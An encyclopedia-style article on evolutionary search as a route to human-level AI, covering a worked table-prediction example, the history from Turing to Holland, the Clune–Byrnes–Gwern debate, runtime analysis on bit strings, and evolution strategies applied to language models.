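# Evolutionary search as a route to human-level artificial intelligence

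## What evolutionary search is and what is claimed for it

Evolutionary search is a method of producing programs, designs and other solutions by trial and selection. A computer scores each candidate in a population, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the process. The method is modelled on natural selection, which produced the human brain, and since the mid-twentieth century some computer scientists have argued that a similar process could produce human-level artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal raises an engineering question, whether search can produce what people cannot design, and a safety question, whether the resulting systems would pursue what their makers intended.

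### The basic loop

A small prediction task contains every part of the method. Suppose a sequence repeats the six symbols 1 1 0 1 0 0 forever, and the aim is a program that predicts the next symbol from the last three. The program can be a table that gives a prediction for each of the eight possible triples, from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Only six of the triples occur in the sequence, and a table's score is the number of those six for which its prediction is correct.

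The search starts from four random tables, A to D, and runs for two generations.

| Table | Predictions after 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 | random | 4 |
| B | 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 | random | 3 |
| C | 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | random | 1 |
| D | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 | random | 2 |
| E | 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 | first three entries from A, the rest from B | 5 |
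| F | 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 | first three entries from B, the rest from A | 2 |
| G | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 | first five entries from E, the rest from A, then one random change | 6 |
| H | 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 | first five entries from A, the rest from E | 4 |

A and B score highest and become the first parents. The program cuts both after the third entry and swaps the pieces, producing E and F, which replace C and D. E scores higher than either parent because it combines correct entries from both. In the next generation, E and A score highest. Cutting them after the fifth entry and swapping the pieces produces H and a table that is wrong only on 110. A random change then flips that entry, and the resulting table, G, predicts the whole sequence. This was lucky, since only one of the eight possible flips raises the score, while two leave it unchanged and five lower it.

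The swapping of pieces is recombination, or crossover, and the random flip is mutation; together they supply the variation. Inheritance is the copying of entries from parent to child, without which each generation would start from nothing. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score, here the count of correct predictions, and the evaluator is the program that does the counting. The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* describes the fitness function as the part that "defines what improvement means". Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, wrote the loop in a general form that, for a search like this one, comes down to a single line:

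next population = select(current population ∪ vary(current population))

Selection depends only on the candidates' scores. Many versions give weak candidates a small chance of becoming parents, because a search that always takes the current best can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves.

### Design, gradient descent and evolution

Another way to fill in the table is direct design, in which people work out a system's parts and how they fit together, then write them down. This is the best method for this sequence, since anyone who sees that 1 1 0 1 0 0 repeats can write the correct table in a minute. But it needs a designer who understands the task well enough to state the answer.

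Gradient descent adjusts a model's numbers step by step in the direction that most reduces the model's error. Let each table entry be a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the next symbol is a 1, and let the error of a prediction be (p − y)², where y is the symbol that comes next. The slope of this error is 2(p − y), and one step replaces p with p − η · 2(p − y), where η is the step size. With η = 0.25, an entry that starts at 0.5 and meets a 1 moves to 0.75, then at the next 1 to 0.875, and so on towards 1. The slope shows which entry to change and in which direction. Evolutionary search uses much less information, since A's score of 4 does not show which two predictions were wrong. But it can be used on more kinds of task. *The Basics*, a textbook chapter on evolutionary algorithms, points out that the method needs only some way to judge how good a candidate is, so it can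 work on circuit layouts or program code, where no slope exists.

Gradient descent is also a search. It tries one possible model after another, and nobody specifies the final numbers in advance. Its great success has been with neural networks, programs built from many simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter from the same textbook, compares the two kinds of search on a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Gradient descent reached 98.9% accuracy on digits outside its training set. Evolutionary methods, run for 300 rounds with a population of 101, ranged from 82.4% for a simple genetic algorithm to 98.1% for CMA-ES, which adapts the size and direction of its mutations as it runs. These are single runs, but one would expect gradient descent to do better where a slope is available.

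The same chapter reports the opposite ranking on a simulated two-legged robot crossing random terrain. Evolved controllers averaged more than 300 points over 100 trials, while PPO, a standard method that estimates slopes from rewards, averaged about 240 to 250. The evolved controllers reached that average only when each score was the mean of sixteen walks, which required sixteen times as much testing. With one walk per score, the best scored about 220 to 230. Much of the advantage therefore came from averaging over several walks, so the comparison is weaker evidence for evolution itself than the 300-point result suggests.

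A language model does the same job as the eight-entry table on a vastly larger scale. It is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Gradient descent searches for the network's weights, but people have mostly designed its layout, so present AI systems already mix design with search.

Evolution and gradient descent can also work together, with evolution as an outer loop that searches over learning systems and gradient descent as an inner loop in which each system learns. In the prediction task, the outer loop could vary the step size η and the number of past symbols the table takes into account, and score each variant by how well it predicts after gradient descent has filled in the table's entries. Animals have the same two levels, since genes vary across generations and each animal learns during its life.

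### Turing, Fogel and Holland

The idea is older than the name "artificial intelligence", and it began with an estimate of labour. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and supposed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough to play it well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty workers would need fifty years to write a program that size, even "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

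Turing's alternative was to build a "child machine", a simple program able to learn, and to educate it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In later terms, the education is an inner loop and the experimenter's revisions are an outer one. The search also involved a good deal of design. Turing expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a random one.

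In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) used a computer to evolve finite-state machines, abstract devices with a limited number of internal states that follow fixed rules to read a symbol, emit a symbol and change state. Random mutation turned a parent machine into an offspring. The computer ran both on the symbols seen so far and made the higher-scoring one the next parent, so no experimenter had to judge them. They chose prediction as the task because they thought purposeful behaviour was impossible without it. In one test, the machines predicted a sequence of four possible symbols, which another machine emitted in response to random input. After 160 predictions, 51.5% were right, compared with about 25% expected from blind guessing. Accuracy rose to 80% when the evolving machines also received the random input. It fell to 40.5%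 when they received an irrelevant input instead, because they evolved to fit an input that held no useful information.

Their 1966 experiments included a repeating sequence of twelve symbols, similar to the one above but longer. Decades later, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel returned to this sequence in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, using populations of 100 machines. Over 750 generations, the best machines approached 100% accuracy. This is a real result, but a person can solve the same task by looking at the sequence.

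John Holland, at the University of Michigan, made recombination central to evolutionary search. He had developed the genetic algorithm by the mid-1960s and set out its theory in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), whose subtitle lists artificial intelligence among its applications. In *Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Holland blamed the poor results of the earliest attempts on their reliance on mutation. In his method, candidates are strings of bits, crossover combines partial solutions from different parents, and mutation flips only about one symbol in 10,000, mainly to keep the population from becoming uniform. By contrast, Fogel's line of work used no recombination.

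Holland also described an obstacle that lasted for decades. A random change to the text of an ordinary program usually breaks it, so he had to devise encodings in which every change still produced a valid program. Language models have since provided another way to avoid the problem, because they can often rewrite code without breaking it.

The early ambitions gave way to more practical uses. Bäck and colleagues recalled that Fogel had offered his method as a way to create artificial intelligence, but by 1997 they discussed all the main branches chiefly as tools for optimisation. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (2015), describe an evolved antenna that flew on a NASA spacecraft and whose shape expert designers would have been unlikely to try. According to *Adaptive Computation*, an article on Holland's legacy, he regarded such applications as a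 bonus. He wanted a general theory of adaptation, and researchers still dispute how far real adaptive systems follow his principles. The ambition to create AI returned in work such as Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn for themselves how to produce general AI.

### Four claims about human-level AI

A human-level system is one that can compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", as Turing hoped machines eventually would. It must be able to learn new fields as well as work in familiar ones. It does not need a body, consciousness or internal workings like those of a brain.

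People make four different claims for evolutionary search, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The boldest is that search is necessary because a mind has too many interacting parts for people to design. Clune, who favours automated search, makes the weaker claim that it is more likely to succeed first, and he allows that hand design might win. The necessity claim is also ambiguous about what kind of search is needed. Gradient descent is a search too, so an argument against direct design doesn't particularly support evolution. Today's leading systems were trained by gradient descent, within architectures that people had mostly designed.

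A more modest claim is that evolutionary search would suffice, given enough computation and the right conditions. This claim has a precedent, because natural selection produced human intelligence. Clune calls this an existence proof, and Kenneth Stanley, a pioneer of evolving neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that evolution had done "all of it in one run of an algorithm" (*Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, 2019). The precedent shows that variation and selection can lead to a mind, at least on one planet with its particular environments and history, but not that they would do so with a programmer's fitness function and simulated world.

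Even if evolutionary search is sufficient to produce human-level AI, it may require more computation than anyone could supply. Clune himself describes the computation behind natural evolution as "unfathomable". Eiben and Smith call evolution "a slow learner" and warn that an algorithm's formal ability to search a space of solutions does not guarantee that it will search it well. They add that the method is easy to divide among many processors, so it benefits from every increase in computing power. Whether greater computing power is enough depends on how much a deliberate search can shorten the natural process, as Turing expected it would.

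Finally, advocates more often assume than argue that a system made capable by selection would also share its makers' goals. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Holland considered it a strength that people could breed working programs without fully understanding them. Clune was more wary, and told Quanta Magazine that it would be "completely hubristic" to think anyone could know the outcome of such processes in advance.

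Even the prediction task leaves a gap of this kind. The triples 000 and 111 never occur in the sequence, so table G's entries for them never affected its score, and G simply kept the 0 and 1 that A had there. Gradient descent would have left both at their starting values. In a richer task, the score can shape behaviour that nobody had in mind. Holland recounts how Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each strategy was a string of 64 bits, one for every possible history of the last three plays, and its fitness was its average payoff. The search soon found tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Further evolution produced a strategy that kept betraying opponents who cooperated regardless, and returned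 to tit for tat when an opponent's past moves showed that betrayal would not work.

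## Whether a mind is too complex to design by hand

Most of the reasoning behind the claim that only a search could find a mind comes from Clune, although his own conclusion is weaker. At full strength, the argument has four premises:

1. A human-level system needs many different components, perhaps hundreds.
2. Nobody knows the right version of most of them, and some are still undiscovered.
3. The components interact, so a version that works in one combination can fail in another.
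4. No team can assemble and debug a machine with that many interacting parts.

If all four hold, human-level AI must come from a search that finds both the parts and the way they fit together.

### Too many parts

Clune calls the usual way to do AI research the manual approach. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and most machine learning papers introduce or refine a single block. Later, somebody has to combine the blocks into a working machine, a step researchers rarely mention. Clune lists nearly sixty candidate blocks and calls the list "very partial". Some are small technical devices, such as skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of a network's layers. Others are whole abilities, such as planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind (understanding what others think and want). The most ambitious projects he knew of had combined about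 six to thirteen blocks, and their makers could not tell how much each block contributed.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about interaction. Suppose a design needs 58 blocks and each comes in two versions. If the blocks did not affect one another, engineers could compare the two versions of each block in turn and settle the design in 116 tests. If every choice can change the value of every other, there are 2⁵⁸ possible machines, about 3 × 10¹⁷, and there is no guarantee that engineers could find the best one without testing them all.

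However, an automated search must choose among the same 3 × 10¹⁷ possible machines. It has an advantage only if it can test many more candidates than people can, or if partly correct designs score well enough to lead it towards better ones. Engineers can also limit interactions by dividing a machine into modules with simple connections between them. Clune is pessimistic about debugging because each block is likely to be a neural network that nobody fully understands, so when the whole machine fails, an engineer may not know which block to adjust.

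He also thinks the work might need something like an Apollo programme, with a large team devoted to one machine for years or decades, whereas science rewards small teams that publish often. This obstacle is organisational, and he accepts that institutions could change.

### Learned parts replace hand-made ones

Clune also argues from history. In the early decades of computer vision, researchers tried to program sight directly, with poor results. They then wrote detectors by hand for features such as edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system, including the feature detectors. The learned systems performed better and were easier to apply to new tasks. Speech recognition and translation also moved from hand-designed to learned systems. Clune expects the design of learning systems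 to be learned next. As early evidence, he cites network layouts found by automated search, which at the time held the records on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard tests of image recognition.

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws a similar conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. In each field, researchers built in their own knowledge and made progress for a while, then reached a plateau and lost to simpler methods that used more computation. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for instance, statistical methods beat entries that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that methods that can use more computation eventually win because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only general methods for discovering them.

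These examples are good evidence that people should not hand-write what a system knows about the world, but much weaker evidence that people cannot hand-write the method by which it learns, which is what the necessity argument requires. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 owed its success to deep search, but it searched through possible moves rather than possible programs. In the cases where learning won, people had written the learning algorithm.

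In *where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024), asked where this reasoning should stop. He wanted to build a machine that drives like a person. Human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones, so he thinks driving software shouldn't either, and should learn about them from data. But a search also produced the DNA, so he asked why it is acceptable to hand-code what DNA contains.

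### AI-generating algorithms

Clune proposes an AI-generating algorithm with three parts, one of which searches for neural network architectures, or layouts. Animal brains consist of many different modules with particular wiring, and he finds the prospect of designing anything similar by hand daunting.

Another part of the proposal is to search for learning algorithms. One version keeps the learning rule fixed and uses the outer loop to find starting weights from which a network can quickly learn any of a range of tasks. Another uses the outer loop to train a network with internal memory until the network's own activity works as a learning rule. Clune's group used an outer loop to address catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones, and reported success over a sequence of 600 tasks. The remaining part is to generate the tasks and worlds in which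 systems learn, which Clune considers the hardest and least understood part.

He insists that this is not an "evolutionary approach", because the outer loop could use evolution, gradient descent, or Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose what to try next. He also avoided the label because many machine learning researchers had rejected evolutionary methods, and he did not want them to dismiss his idea by association.

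The proposal still involves design, because researchers would choose the materials, such as the types of artificial neuron, and would have to identify the conditions that make the process productive. Clune hypothesizes that this requires fewer building blocks than making a mind by hand does. He does not estimate either number, and he concedes that his method needed more computation than anyone had in 2019, which gave the manual approach an advantage.

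### The cost in understanding

An evolutionary search can find a machine that works without anyone learning why it works. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called this drawback "subsystem inscrutability" in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006). Engineers understand the parts of a designed system, so they can predict its behaviour and reuse a part elsewhere. With an evolved system, they know the process that produced it but not how it operates inside, and they cannot tell where one part ends and the next begins without serious reverse engineering. Jurvetson's example is a number-sorting program evolved by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, which worked well but consisted of "inscrutable and mysterious code". Jurvetson adds that taking it apart would have given little general insight into evolved programs, but this is a guess, since Hillis did not take it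 apart.

Gradient descent has the same drawback, although Jurvetson presents it as a difference between evolution and design, because people can't tell what a trained network does by reading its weights. For the necessity argument, this means that search solves only half of the debugging problem. People no longer need to understand the machine to build it, but it is just as hard to check or repair afterwards. Clune expects this, and if search produced general AI first, he would still want people to build one by hand in order to understand it.

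### Who designs the learning algorithm

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes agrees that search is the right way to produce complicated, unreadable models, but he expects people to write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argues against a scenario in which an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is then intelligent by itself. He thinks AGI could well involve two of these elements, but not all three. For example, people might use an outer loop to tune the number of layers or the step size of a learning algorithm they had designed.

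Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, which puts engineers in the place of evolution. Learning within a person's lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model.

His main reason is that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier is one example, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks and everything else look like. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because it can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to turn up again.

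The length of each run also limits how much an outer loop can contribute. Byrnes expects an early human-level system to need at least weeks or months to build a common-sense picture of the world from nothing. Suppose each run takes a month and the search can do 1,000 runs at once. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates supplies at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information, so ten years of monthly rounds would supply at most about 1,200 bits, or about 150 characters of text. Byrnes argues that programmers would not wait that long and would instead inspect each run, form a theory of what went wrong and test a fix, much as Turing expected his experimenter to do.

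This estimate is too pessimistic if researchers can use short runs on small tasks to predict which algorithms will do well in long ones. Byrnes's two arguments are also in some tension, because the simpler a learning algorithm is, the fewer bits a search needs to find it. But simplicity helps human designers too, so it doesn't settle which route takes fewer resources.

Byrnes adds that an algorithm nobody understands will run slowly. If a search can only arrange matrix multiplications, and the system needs to sort a list or store records, the search will have to build a clumsy substitute from them. Ordinary code on the same chip might be orders of magnitude faster. One commenter on the essay, who like Byrnes had no measurements, replied that designers can choose a network layout that suits the hardware, and expected the slowdown for almost any useful algorithm to be far less than tenfold.

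Byrnes also appeals to precedent. Engineers who wanted to copy flying animals studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of flying machines. The same commenter objected that machine learning, unlike aeronautics, already relies on enormous automated searches. Byrnes conceded, "Outside views only go so far."

### Gwern's objections

The writer Gwern complained in the comments on the essay that Byrnes had not engaged with the Bitter Lesson, with Clune or with research in which search finds learning algorithms. One of his examples was Google Research's *AutoML-Zero*, in which evolution started from empty programs and rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them. Another was an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) for rules for learning from rewards, known as reinforcement learning. Gwern credited that search with inventing temporal-difference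 learning, a well-known rule that corrects a prediction of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later prediction.

Byrnes replied to the Bitter Lesson that every success Sutton describes is a learning algorithm that people wrote. In response to Co-Reyes and colleagues, he said that running their best algorithm would first require writing what he guessed to be thousands of lines of code, all based on human knowledge of reinforcement learning. The search had supplied one missing formula, which he calculated held at most 104 bits, as much as thirteen characters of text. He was not surprised that it rediscovered an existing rule, because the researchers had deliberately made the search space wide enough to include such rules. They could also explain why the winning formula made sense, whereas nobody can explain the weights of an image classifier simply by looking at them.

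This is a good answer about that experiment, but it leaves out AutoML-Zero, which began with much less human knowledge. However, AutoML-Zero only rediscovered old methods on small problems. Byrnes also said he knew of no radical search for learning algorithms that had led to state-of-the-art results, but that is now out of date. Gwern's *‘meta-learning’ directory* lists work by Oh and colleagues (2025) on DiscoRL, a machine-discovered reinforcement learning method that outperformed those designed by people.

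The two writers may disagree less than their exchange suggests. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a slow outer process that trains and constrains a fast inner one. The outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, learns inefficiently but measures what really counts, so it can correct the inner process when that goes wrong. Such an outer process could be a valuable check even if it did little of the design.

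Language models, which other commenters raised, are a harder problem for Byrnes. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent, not a programmer, produced this ability while training the model to predict text. Byrnes granted that the model learns in a sense, but denied that it can keep extending its knowledge indefinitely unless the outer algorithm keeps updating its weights. He considered this the weakest part of his case, because an outer search might produce a system that starts out knowing a great deal and can also keep learning by itself. He doubted that it would, because training would reward prior knowledge just as readily as the ability to learn.

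### What today's models show

The language models of 2026 provide a partial test of both sides. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single 200-line file that trains and runs a small GPT-style model. It includes the data, the code that splits text into tokens, the calculation of gradients, the network and the training loop. Karpathy describes everything beyond this as "just efficiency".

Full-scale training involves many more decisions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. Its developers trained it on 7.1 trillion tokens of text, mathematics and code, then put it through five more stages, which included training on longer texts, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The leading models with public weights now share the general layout, in which only part of the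 network works on each token. People can still write this recipe down and follow it, but the weights it produces are far larger. At two bytes each they fill 32 gigabytes, while a 200-line program takes up about ten kilobytes. This ratio exaggerates the difference in complexity, since many weights may be redundant, but the difference is still very large.

This is strong evidence against the premise that people must find and assemble dozens or hundreds of separate parts. A GPT-type network contains several blocks from Clune's list, such as attention and skip connections, but it has no purpose-built module for planning, causal reasoning or theory of mind. Any of these abilities that a model has came from training. Clune anticipated that a few blocks might be enough, and wrote that this would validate his approach because it looks for a few simple blocks. But people found the blocks used today,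 so the success of those blocks is not evidence that the search has to be automated.

The premise could still hold for whatever separates these models from human-level AI. Byrnes thinks the gap is large. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he attributes language models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitating people, and points out that no model could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Very few people could do that either, so the example requires far more than ordinary human ability. But if Byrnes is right about the gap, a human-level system may need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

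The evidence suggests that the contents of a mind are too complex to write by hand. Nobody could have worked out 16 billion weights manually, and interpreting them after training is also hard. Byrnes allows that people might come to understand any single item in a learned model of the world, but there would be millions of items, and a system that kept learning would keep changing them. However, gradient descent benefited greatly from trillions of tokens of text that record the results of human thought, and natural selection had no comparable data.

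None of this makes evolution necessary. Gradient descent found the weights, and the outer loop that improved the recipe was largely researchers trying ideas and keeping those that worked. The necessity claim would become more plausible if recipes found by researchers stopped improving short of human level while machine-discovered ones kept getting better. Until then, developers have an economic reason to use evolution sparingly. Quintin Pope notes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the best known way to turn a fixed amount of computation into capability is to train one large model, rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Developers do use small models to tune the training process before a large run, which is the modest kind of outer loop that Byrnes expected. A more ambitious one would have to find improvements that add more capability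 than using the same computation to train a larger model.

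## How mutation and selection find solutions, and when they fail

An evolutionary search can solve one problem in about a thousand trials and have no realistic chance of solving another with as many possible answers. The difference depends on how the score changes from one candidate to the next. Strings of 100 bits are a good example because simple arithmetic gives the expected number of trials.

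### The 100-bit string

A random first guess at a hidden target string of 100 bits will have about 50 bits wrong. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one parent. At each step it copies the parent to make a child and flips each of the child's bits with probability 1/100. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Theorists measure the running time in evaluations, meaning the number of candidates scored before the algorithm finds the target.

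Suppose the score is the number of bits that match the target. With s bits wrong, the child is certain to improve if mutation flips one of those s bits and leaves the other 99 alone. The chance of this is s × (1/100) × 0.99⁹⁹, or about s/270. For a string of n bits, *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives the matching bound s/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/s evaluations, and the waits for every s from n down to 1 add up to

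en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ e · n · ln n

For n = 100, e · n · ln n is about 1,250 evaluations. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070, partly because the first guess already has half the bits right. Fixing the last wrong bit takes about 270 evaluations, since most mutations either miss it or also flip a correct bit.

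Now suppose we change only the scoring, so that the complete target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Nearly every comparison is a tie, so the parent wanders at random, and the search needs about 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations, or 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would take about 40 trillion years.

A misleading score is worse. Suppose the score counts the *wrong* bits, except that the target scores 101. The search climbs to the string with every bit wrong, and from there only a mutation that flips all 100 bits at once can raise the score. The chance of that is (1/100)¹⁰⁰, so finding the target from there takes 10²⁰⁰ evaluations on average, far more than random guessing would need.

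Researchers picture these scores as a fitness landscape, in which each candidate is a place, its score is the height of that place, and candidates one small mutation apart are neighbours. The matching-bits score makes a single hill, the all-or-nothing score makes a flat plain with one spike, and the misleading score makes a hill that leads away from the spike.

The search can make gradual progress even if the target isn't simple, as long as partly correct answers earn partial credit. *Optimal Parameter Settings for the (1+(λ, λ)) Genetic Algorithm* (2016) points out that an algorithm with no built-in preference for particular bits takes just as long on any hidden string as on a string of all ones. According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), the time also stays within the order of n ln n for any weighted sum of the bits, even if each bit is worth twice as much as the next.

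Most practical problems fall between the hill and the plain. If the 100 bits form ten blocks of ten, and a block scores only when it is complete, a search that works through one block at a time needs at most 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 evaluations. A search can therefore handle the interacting parts that worry Clune if small groups of parts add to the score separately.

The landscape also depends on the kind of mutation, because that determines which candidates are neighbours. Using a language model to rewrite code can therefore make a problem easier without changing how candidates are scored, while novelty search keeps the same mutations and changes what is rewarded.

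### Recombination and population size

Recombination helps when the parents have different errors. Suppose two parents each have ten wrong bits, all in different places, so they disagree at 20 positions. A child that takes each bit at random from either parent gets ten of those positions wrong on average, so the typical child is no better than its parents. But the children vary, and about one in 48 has five or fewer wrong bits. Mutation alone would need up to about 175 evaluations to get from ten wrong bits to five.

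This advantage disappears when the parents share their mistakes, because combining them cannot correct a bit that both have wrong. Members of a population descended from one successful candidate soon share the same mistakes unless mutation or weaker selection keeps the population varied.

Crossover can also repair the damage that mutation does. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ, λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) analyses an algorithm that makes several heavily mutated children, picks the best, and crosses it back with the parent, which removes most of the harmful changes. On the matching-bits problem, its expected time grows no faster than n√(log n), which is less than n log n for long strings. Neither use of crossover helps with the all-or-nothing score, because that score doesn't distinguish a better parent from a worse one.

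A larger population mostly saves time rather than evaluations. With one bit left to correct, 270 children scored at once have a 63% chance of including the target, so 270 machines could probably finish in a round or two. At the start, when half the bits are wrong, a handful of children would be enough, so most of the 270 are wasted. On the flat plain, a million machines reduce 10³⁰ rounds to 10²⁴, which is still impractical. A population can also explore several hills at once, whereas a single parent may get stuck on the first one it climbs.

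### Estimating a slope from scores

The weights of a neural network are numbers, so a mutation can be a small random nudge to all of them at once. The method known as evolution strategies combines many such nudges into one step. Let θ be the list of weights, F(θ) the network's score, ε a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ the size of the mutation. A mutant is then θ + σε. The method tries to raise the average score of the mutants around θ:

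J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here E means the average over all possible ε. To find the slope of J, write x for a mutant. J is the average of F(x), with each x weighted by its probability density p(x), which is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Moving θ changes how likely each x is but not what x scores, so only p needs differentiating. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(x) · (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, this equals p(x) · ε/σ, and therefore

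∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

In practice, a computer scores N mutants, multiplies each nudge by its score and takes the average, without using the slope of F. Before multiplying, it can subtract the mean score from every score, which hardly changes the expected result because the nudges average to zero. The weights then move towards nudges that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

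The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate contains noise. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out how much for a network with d weights whose score rises at a constant rate in one direction. For each unit that the estimate moves in the right direction, it moves about √((d − 1)/N) units in irrelevant ones. With 1,000 mutants, this gives:

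| Number of weights | Noise per unit of signal | Angle between estimate and true slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 5° |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 45° |
| 1 million | 32 | 88.2° |
| 7 billion | 2,600 | 89.98° |

A step at 90° would make no progress. Keeping the angle at 45° requires the number of mutants to grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a million weights needs about a million evaluations for each step. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate slopes in a neural network, finds the slope for every weight at once, using about as much computation as three evaluations. This is the main reason gradient descent became the dominant method for large networks.

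### Where evolution keeps an advantage

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, argued that training a model can be easier than its number of weights suggests. For example, giving a linear model every input twice doubles its weights but makes the task no harder. They also identified conditions under which evolution has an advantage over methods that calculate gradients.

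Some scores have no usable slope, such as the result of a game that ends in a win or a loss. Averaging the score F over mutants smooths its sharp edges, so the average, J, can have a slope where F has none. But averaging doesn't help if every mutant scores zero, because the estimated slope is then zero too.

Delayed rewards also favour evolution. Policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, try random actions and then estimate which of them earned the reward. The variance of that estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies randomly change the weights once, before the first action, so longer tasks don't add this variance. Reinforcement learning can reduce the problem by discounting later rewards, but this biases the estimate if actions have lasting effects.

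The method also suits large numbers of cheap machines. Each machine can use shared random seeds to regenerate the random changes the others made to the weights, so it needs to send out only its scores. Machines that share the work of gradient descent must exchange a number for every weight. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440.

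Their other results were mixed. They compared evolution with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method at the time, on 51 Atari games. With about the same computation, evolution did better on 23 and worse on 28, and it used three times as many frames of play. On the harder robot tasks, it needed up to eight times as much simulated experience as a policy gradient method. The networks were also small. The robot controllers had two hidden layers of 64 units each.

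### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using only 30 mutants per step, even though the table above makes searching over that many weights look hopeless. They contrasted these 30 mutants with populations of 10,000 or more in earlier work on much smaller networks, although Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, put the largest population in the 2017 experiments at 1,440.

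Qiu and colleagues saved memory by regenerating each nudge from its random seed, one layer at a time. They converted the 30 scores into z-scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and added up the nudges, each weighted by its z-score. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared evolution with PPO and with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. With the same number of scored answers, evolution raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO.

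This lead did not hold up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary code with a different implementation of GRPO, and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Two of the models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
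| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

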